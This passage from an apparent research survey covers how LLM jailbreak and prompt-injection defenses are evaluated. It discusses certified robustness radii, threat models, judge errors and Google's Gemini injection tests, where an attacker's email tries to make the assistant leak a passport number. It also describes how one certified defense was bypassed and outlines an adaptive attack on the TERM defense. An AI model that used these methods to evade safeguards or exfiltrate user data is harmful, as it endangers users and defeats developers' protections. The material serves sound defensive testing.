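No method can prove a better bound from g(x) alone, because the knapsack solution describes a possible detector that reaches the bound exactly. Stronger certificates need more information about the real detector, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change.

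### How far the certificates reach

The detectors in this study are chat models with an instruction to label each request as safe or unsafe. For each of 50 harmful requests, Chen and colleagues estimated g from a million noisy versions and used the lower end of a 99% confidence range. The average certified radii, in tokens, were:

| Detector and setting | Random masking | Random replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
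| Vicuna-7B, whole prompt | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B, whole prompt | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, whole prompt | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o, whole prompt | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Llama-3-8B, suffix setting | 6.57 | 6.41 |

In the first four rows, the attacker may replace any tokens, and the noise affects 10% of the tokens. In the suffix setting, the first ten tokens stay fixed and free of noise. The noise affects 25% of the region after them, which consists of the rest of the request and some added padding. The radius counts replaced tokens within that region, so a radius of 6.41 doesn't mean the detector withstands every added suffix of six tokens.

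These results depend on a very low threshold. The system flags a prompt if at least 0.0046% of its noisy versions, or about one in 22,000, look harmful. At a threshold of 10%, the average radius was zero in all six whole-prompt combinations that Chen and colleagues rechecked. They chose the low threshold after testing 100,000 noisy versions of each prompt in a harmless set without a false alarm. But since they used the same prompts to set the threshold, the test doesn't show how often the system would flag other harmless prompts.

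Such a detector would also need a lot of computation. If a prompt is right at the threshold, the system needs about 100,000 noisy copies for a 99% chance of seeing at least one that looks harmful. In the I²-GCG tests of masking and replacement, the chatbot answered only one noisy version.

For masking, the threshold limits the radius even if the detector is perfect. When g(x) is 1, the guarantee is βᵈ, which drops below the threshold at five tokens with 10% masking and at eight tokens with 25%. The average radius of 6.57 is therefore close to the maximum of 7 for 25% masking. To cover 20 replaced tokens at that rate, the threshold would have to be about one in a trillion.

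In the suffix setting, heavier masking gives larger radii, with an average of 12.35 tokens at 50% masking. When masking applies to the whole prompt, however, heavier masking hides more of the request, and the Llama-3 detector's average radius falls from 1.82 tokens at 10% masking to 0.94 at 50%.

I²-GCG used 20-token suffixes, about three times the certified 6.41 tokens. For attacks of that length, the search gives an upper bound of 80% to 88% for masking and replacement, and the certificates at the default settings give no useful lower bound. The two methods also measure different things, since the search counts a chatbot's refusals and the certificates cover a detector's decisions.

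The radii of about two tokens look less poor given how short the requests are. For each request, Chen and colleagues estimated the fewest tokens whose removal would make it harmless, then subtracted one. The result averaged 2.12. With more changes than that, some altered prompts are harmless, and a good detector should let them through. The gap between the certified radius and this estimate is wider for longer text. When they repeated each request five times, the average estimate rose to 14.60, but the certified radius for random replacement reached only 6.62.

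### Attacks outside the guarantee

All of these radii count only replaced tokens, not insertions or deletions. One extra token at the start of a prompt shifts every later token, which can count as replacing nearly all of them. Long handwritten jailbreaks are also far outside a radius of two or six tokens. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that read both images and text, but only against changes to the image, so the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the text.

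The defense by Kumar and colleagues checks every substring of a prompt. It offers much larger radii against suffixes, because no added text can hide a request that the checking model classifies as harmful. The number of checks grows quickly with length, since a prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 substrings. The defense also refuses a prompt when the added text has made the request harmless, so Chen and colleagues warn that even an infinite radius can mislead.

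Schwinn and colleagues got around this guarantee in 2023 by wording the instruction more vaguely so that it looked harmless. They had first tried removing the instruction entirely and getting the harmful answer with an optimized string alone, but this was difficult with GCG.

Schwinn and colleagues describe the certified claim as broken. The theorem still holds, but their one example is enough to disprove the broader claim that the certificate protects a chatbot against adversarial prompts. The example doesn't show how often the method would work, and they call it an illustration rather than a full evaluation. They built the attack in less than a day.

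## What an adaptive evaluation requires

A defense's designers are usually the people best placed to find its weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues ask designers to spend some time trying to break their own defenses by hand. The following procedure is based on the mistakes that misled earlier testers.

1. State the threat model, which is what the attacker may change, know and spend. Otherwise nobody can tell which inputs the result covers.
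2. Attack the whole defended system, and split text into tokens exactly as the deployed system does. A suffix built for the bare model may fail for reasons that a real attacker would simply correct.
3. Include the defense in the attack's objective. If the loss ignores a filter, nothing steers the search towards text that passes it.
4. Run the same attack with the same budget on the undefended model. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defense is weak evidence.
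5. Try the search on cases with known solutions, to measure how often it misses one.
6. Raise the compute until the success rate levels off. While the rate is still rising, it depends on the budget as much as on the defense.
7. Use several kinds of attack, including gradient-free search and people, because they find different inputs.
8. Repeat the test wherever the defense, the search or the model involves randomness, since a single run may be lucky or unlucky.
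9. Check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, both successes and failures.
10. Report the remaining robustness as an upper bound, along with the attack and the budget that produced it.

### What the attacker may do

In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues listed six choices that a threat model for a chatbot should specify, each ranging from a narrow setting to a broad one.

| Choice | Narrow | Broad |
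| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's standing instructions to the chatbot | Written to resist this attack | None |
| Part of the input that the attacker controls | A suffix after a fixed request | The whole input |
| Kind of input | Text only | Images or audio as well |
| Target | One exact reply | Any unwanted behavior |
| Number of tokens the attacker may change | A fixed number | No limit |
| Point of entry | Text | Embeddings |

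They recommend limiting the attacker as little as possible, because a defense that holds only under narrow limits is more likely to fail once someone relaxes them. They got past the certified defense by changing the request, which the defense assumed was fixed.

Nasr and colleagues also consider how much access the attacker has to the model. They distinguish full white-box access, access to the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens but not to its parameters, and access to only the final text. The probabilities help a search a good deal because they change before the reply does.

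Google DeepMind's threat model for its Gemini models is an example of a precise one. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, consider an attacker who sends the user an email or shares a calendar event. When the user asks for a summary, Gemini reads the attacker's text, which tries to make it call another function and pass on something private, such as the user's passport number. The attacker writes the text x but knows neither the private data d nor the conversation u. The best text is therefore the one that works most often across all of them, which means the x that maximizes

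E[A(M(u, d, x), d)]

Here M is the model's output, and A is 1 if the output contains a correct function call carrying the private data and 0 otherwise. The attacker can't average over real users, so Shi and colleagues wrote 2,000 synthetic conversations for each scenario. They optimized the text on some conversations and measured its success on others.

They chose this goal because an attacker can send one such message to many people with little effort. But some attackers would set themselves an easier goal, such as writing a text tailored to one person whose conversations they can partly guess. That text only has to work once, so a low success rate for universal messages wouldn't show that this person is safe.

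### What the search should optimize

A search needs a score that measures partial progress, not just success or failure. One of the attacks in the Gemini tests, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses a language model to propose variations of a text and discards the weak ones. For jailbreaks, a judge model normally rates each reply on a scale. Shi and colleagues found such ratings unhelpful for prompt injection, because Gemini either sent the private data or didn't. They instead scored each reply by its edit distance from the desired function call, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. A reply that called the right function without the private data then scored better than an ordinary summary of the email, so the search could build on it.

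A defense that only blocks or accepts creates the same difficulty. The tester should use the number behind the decision, such as a filter's confidence score, or build a substitute for it.

Shi and colleagues attacked the core Gemini model without the further safeguards in the public version. Testing the model separately helps a developer decide where to improve it, but doesn't measure the product's robustness. If the safeguards only block inputs and outputs, any attack that defeats the product also defeats the core model, so the product is at least as robust as the core. But an attack on the core gives only an upper bound on the core's robustness, so the product could be more or less robust than that bound. Only an attack on the complete system can narrow the estimate of the product's robustness.

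### Why the undefended model matters

When Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters in 2023, they optimized their suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco together, then tried them on five models. The table shows how often the suffixes worked with no added defense and how many of the prompts got past the basic filter.

| Model | Attack success rate, no added defense | Prompts that passed the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
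| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 0% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 0% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 0% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 1% |

The filter blocked nearly every attack on all five models. If a developer had tested it only on ChatGLM, an attack success rate of 1% or less would have been weak evidence that the filter worked, because the rate without it was only 4%. The filter could have prevented at most four successes per hundred attempts on ChatGLM, compared with the 96 it prevented on Guanaco with the same suffixes.

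Having few test cases makes the problem worse. An attack that succeeds 4% of the time has about a 13% chance of failing on all 50 requests in a test, even if the defense does nothing.

The 4% doesn't show that ChatGLM was robust either, since nobody had optimized the suffixes on it. A tester who wants to use ChatGLM should first run the optimizer on it without the filter. If the success rate is high, the attack is strong enough for the comparison. Otherwise, the tester needs a different attack or model.

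The same issue comes up in *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defense that adjusts a model's internal activations while it writes a reply. The paper deserves credit for also reporting results for the undefended models. On Gemma-2-9B, its GCG prompts failed 90% of the time without the defense and 92% with it, a difference of one prompt in a pool of 50. On Llama-3.1-8B, the failure rate rose from 60% to 100%, which is a real effect on those prompts. If the paper had reported only the defended figures, the two results would have looked much alike.

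An attack can also fail because the model can't do what the attacker wants. Shi and colleagues found that models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, and they warn against mistaking a lack of ability for security. A simple control is to have the user ask for the same action directly. If the model can't send an email when the user asks, for example, its failure to send one for an attacker isn't evidence of robustness.

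To be comparable, the two runs should use the same requests, judge and number of attempts, and about the same effort to tune the attack. The tester should also measure ordinary usefulness in both runs because, as Rando and colleagues note, a model can be safe simply because it refuses everything.

### How long to search, and with what

A success rate that has stopped rising is reassuring only if it leveled off after the search began to work. A rate that stays at zero may mean that the search hasn't yet made progress, as in the early rounds of the attack on Data Sentinel. A rate of zero is more informative if the same search, with the same budget, succeeds on the undefended model and finds the solutions planted in a test.

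Shi and colleagues measured budgets in queries to the target model. Their attacks tried each candidate on 25 to 50 conversations at a time to avoid fitting the text to just one. In every scenario, at least one of three attacks found a text that worked on more than 70% of the test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defense against prompt injection. TAP came close to 100% in nearly all scenarios, without the access to probabilities that the other two attacks used.

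One of those two, Beam Search, searches for tokens without using a gradient. It starts from a plain request for the private data, adds random tokens, and keeps those that make the desired function call more probable. In preliminary tests it was more efficient than GCG at finding texts that worked across conversations, so the team stopped evaluating GCG. They give no figures for that comparison, so it is weak evidence about GCG in general. Still, Google's testers preferred random tokens even though Google could have computed gradients on its own model.

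A thorough test still includes human attackers. The Gemini team found its first successful injections by hand, then automated the search because the models changed too quickly for manual testing. Nasr and colleagues, whose contest participants beat every challenge, advise companies to give human attackers full details of the defense. They ask academics who design defenses to publish their code and provide an easy way to send prompts to the defended system, so that others can attack it.

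An evaluation that uses several attacks must also count a request as defended only if it withstands all of them, because an attacker can pick whichever attack works best for that request. On Llama-3.1-8B, TERM blocked 97.0% of attacks on average over seven kinds of attack, with rates from 89% to 100%. The seven kinds got through 11%, 1%, 1%, 0%, 2%, 3% and 3% of the time, which adds up to 21%. If all seven had used the same requests, the share that withstood every attack would have been between 79% and 89%, depending on how much the successes overlapped. AutoAttack, the standard suite for image classifiers, already counts an input as robust only if every attack in the suite fails on it.

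Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. A tester should state how many tries the attacker gets and report the undefended model's results for the same number of tries.

### What the judge counted

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tried 250 attack prompts on each of seven open models and judged every reply in two ways. Their rule-based judge counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or had fewer than 50 characters, and as a successful attack otherwise. Their content judge was a language model, Phi-4, that labeled replies as harmful, partly harmful, refusals or confused. The attack success rates for four of the models were:

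| Model | Rule-based judge | Content judge, harmful or partly harmful | Content judge, harmful only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B was more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-3-8B under the rule-based judge, but almost equally vulnerable under the content judge. Much of the gap arose because the rule-based judge counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successful attacks. Its refusal list used straight apostrophes, but the model often wrote curly ones. Without those 49, the successes against Llama-3.1-8B fall from 102 to 53, or 21.2%, which is close to the 16.8% for Llama-3-8B.

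For Mistral-7B, the rule-based judge gave a much lower rate than the content judge, so its errors don't all go in the same direction and no single correction would fix them.

The content judge needs checking as well. It saw only the first 500 characters of each reply, and it was Phi-4, one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers. Across all seven models, it labeled 2.6% of replies harmful, or 29.1% counting those it labeled partly harmful. Niloy and Rahaman decided to count the partly harmful replies after seeing the content judge's results. They haven't yet validated either judge against human labels, and in a preliminary check, a person without special expertise found much less harm than the content judge did. The study is therefore good evidence that a judge can create a difference between two models, but it doesn't reliably measure how vulnerable any of them is.

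The same error can make a defense look effective. Niloy and Rahaman also tested a defense that adds a safety reminder to the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced successful attacks from nine in 20 to one in 20, according to the rule-based judge. Some of those nine may have been refusals that the judge missed because they contained curly apostrophes. If the reminder changed only the wording of the refusals, the count could have fallen without any reply becoming safer. Niloy and Rahaman call these results provisional for this reason.

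A strong search makes judge errors more likely because it selects for high scores, including those the judge wrongly gives to harmless replies. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. When there are too many to check, a tester can check random samples of the successes and failures from both the defended and undefended runs. Checking only the successes would leave out harmful replies that the judge marked as harmless.

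Hand checking also has limits. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise have trouble telling whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Prompt injection is easier to judge because software can check what the assistant did. In the Gemini tests, an attack succeeded only if the assistant made a valid function call with the right address and private data; writing out the call as text didn't count.

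Judge errors also affect whether a result is an upper bound on robustness. If the judge misses some harmful replies, the true robustness is lower than the reported figure, and the bound still holds. But if it counts refusals as successful attacks, the reported figure may be too low to be an upper bound. Llama-3.1-8B's measured robustness was 59.2% with the rule-based judge and 81.6% with the content judge. A tester who wants to report an upper bound should therefore take the most care to avoid counting false successes.

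### What defense papers test

Practice in 2026 is mixed. The SecPO and TrapSuffix papers report adaptive attacks on their own defenses, as do Derya and Sunar for their detector, but the attacks on TrapSuffix were weak. These few papers can't show how common such tests are.

The TERM paper has no adaptive test. Dang and colleagues used the same fixed prompts against every defense on a given model and left adaptive attacks and multi-turn conversations to future work. They were otherwise careful. They compared TERM with seven other defenses and measured how often it refused harmless requests and how much it reduced the models' accuracy at mathematics, which was by up to 3.8 percentage points.

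TERM's design suggests what an adaptive attack could try. The defense measures attention entropy, which is high when the model spreads its attention over many earlier tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. At each step t of the reply, it computes

ΔH = H_t − H_base − δ

where H_t is the entropy over the latest tokens, H_base is the entropy at the end of the prompt, and δ is a small margin. If ΔH stays positive for several steps, TERM weakens or reverses the changes that one layer makes to the activations of recent tokens. When ΔH is negative, it does almost nothing.

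The attacker writes the prompt, which gives them some influence over H_base. A prompt that made attention unusually diffuse at its end would raise this reference, and TERM might then stay inactive while the model answered. The reference does seem to restrain the defense, since refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.4% to 77.8% when Dang and colleagues removed it. An adaptive attack would add a term to its loss that rewards a high H_base or penalizes a positive ΔH during the reply. Attackers may be unable to find a prompt that does this and also gets a harmful answer, but testing on the fixed prompts does not show whether they can.

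### What static sets are good for

A static set can show that a defense fails if even one old prompt still works. It costs little to run, so a developer can repeat it after every update to check whether old weaknesses have returned. It also measures protection against people who copy published prompts, who may be most of a service's attackers.

Fixed prompts also let evaluators compare results prompt by prompt. On Qwen3-14B, 15.85% of the attack prompts succeeded against the undefended model but failed with TERM, while another 8.62% succeeded only with TERM. Reporting only the average gain of about seven points would leave out the prompts that the defense made more effective.

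A good result on a static set of attacks is much less useful than a good result against adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses with attack success rates near zero on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

### What developers report

Google's report on Gemini strongly supports adaptive testing. Shi and colleagues write that many defenses did well on their static test set and then failed after small changes to the attack. Google runs its suite of attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and it used the results to train Gemini 2.5 to recognize injected instructions. Shi and colleagues caution that training against known attacks can't justify a claim of true robustness, because nobody can list every possible attack, and they recommend further defenses outside the model.

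Google has advantages over outside testers, including access to the undefended model and its probabilities, and the freedom to send it large numbers of queries. Its published scenarios cover only email and calendar functions and three kinds of private data. Shi and colleagues say these are representative of a wider internal set, which outsiders can't check.

Other developers have relied on fixed prompts. Nasr and colleagues list 2025 documents from xAI and Meta's Llama team among work that reuses static sets. Nasr and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so all three companies have staff who know how to run strong adaptive attacks, but that doesn't show how thoroughly each company tests its own products.

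### Cost and known test suites

A full adaptive evaluation takes a lot of compute. If each GCG run uses 256,000 forward passes, testing 100 requests with and without the defense, three times each, takes about 154 million passes. If the defense runs the chatbot on ten copies of every prompt, the total rises to about 845 million. These totals cover only one kind of attack and exclude tuning and any further runs to check whether the success rate levels off with more compute.

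AutoAttack gave image classifiers a reasonable minimum test that is easy to run and nearly automatic. This was possible because image researchers agreed on a limit for pixel changes, a wrong label is easy to recognize, and gradients usually guided the search well. Language models have no such standard test. Nasr and colleagues consider reinforcement learning and evolutionary search promising, but less reliable than projected gradient descent is on images. They chose the attack they thought would work against each defense, a choice that is hard to automate.

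If someone built a standard suite, developers would start to optimize against it. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own attacks shouldn't become such a target. Google came close to this problem with Gemini 2.5. A fourth attack in its suite rewrites successful injections in many styles, and Google used it mainly to produce training data for that model. Gemini 2.5 therefore learned from attacks related to those in its test suite. Running the attacks afresh on each new model helps, because they can find texts that weren't in the training data, but they still search in the same ways. SecOPD, a defense against prompt injection, looked strong under one adaptive attack and weak under another two months later. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping at least one kind of attack out of the defense's development.

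In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues suggested measuring such overfitting by adding new test sets over time and comparing a defense's results on the old and new sets. A large drop on the new set suggests that the defense was fitted to the old one.

### Simpler problems

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks and defenses has become harder to evaluate since it moved to language models, and they doubt that it is making progress. Part of the problem, they say, is that companies can change closed models without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a result a month later or even find out which version it tested. Companies also surround models with filters and keep the details secret. This may protect users, but it prevents outsiders from running the adaptive tests that would measure that protection.

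They propose that each paper state whether it aims at real-world security or scientific understanding. A paper about security may show that a deployed product can be made to do harm, even if nobody can define that harm exactly. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should pick a narrow, formal problem, as image researchers did when they limited pixel changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier guide to testing image classifiers, makes a similar distinction. It lists protecting against real attackers and measuring progress in machine learning as separate reasons to test a defense.

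In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues made a similar proposal. They think current tests confuse whether a model's refusals match what its developer wants with whether an attacker can overcome them. If people disagree about which answers are harmful, they will also disagree about which attacks succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues want simpler problems with measurable outcomes, open models that everyone can test, and shared leaderboards, and they criticize the emphasis on breaking the newest closed model. They see the simpler problems as an addition to broad safety testing.

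A narrow problem for text might limit the attacker to a prefix of fixed length and require one exact harmless output. Software could then check whether each attack succeeded, and researchers could plant solutions and measure how many a search misses. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such limits are artificial, and that the field dropped them because real attackers can write whatever they like. The objection is a good reason not to present success on a narrow problem as security, but narrow problems are still useful because a defense that can't withstand a short prefix is unlikely to withstand an attacker with no limits.
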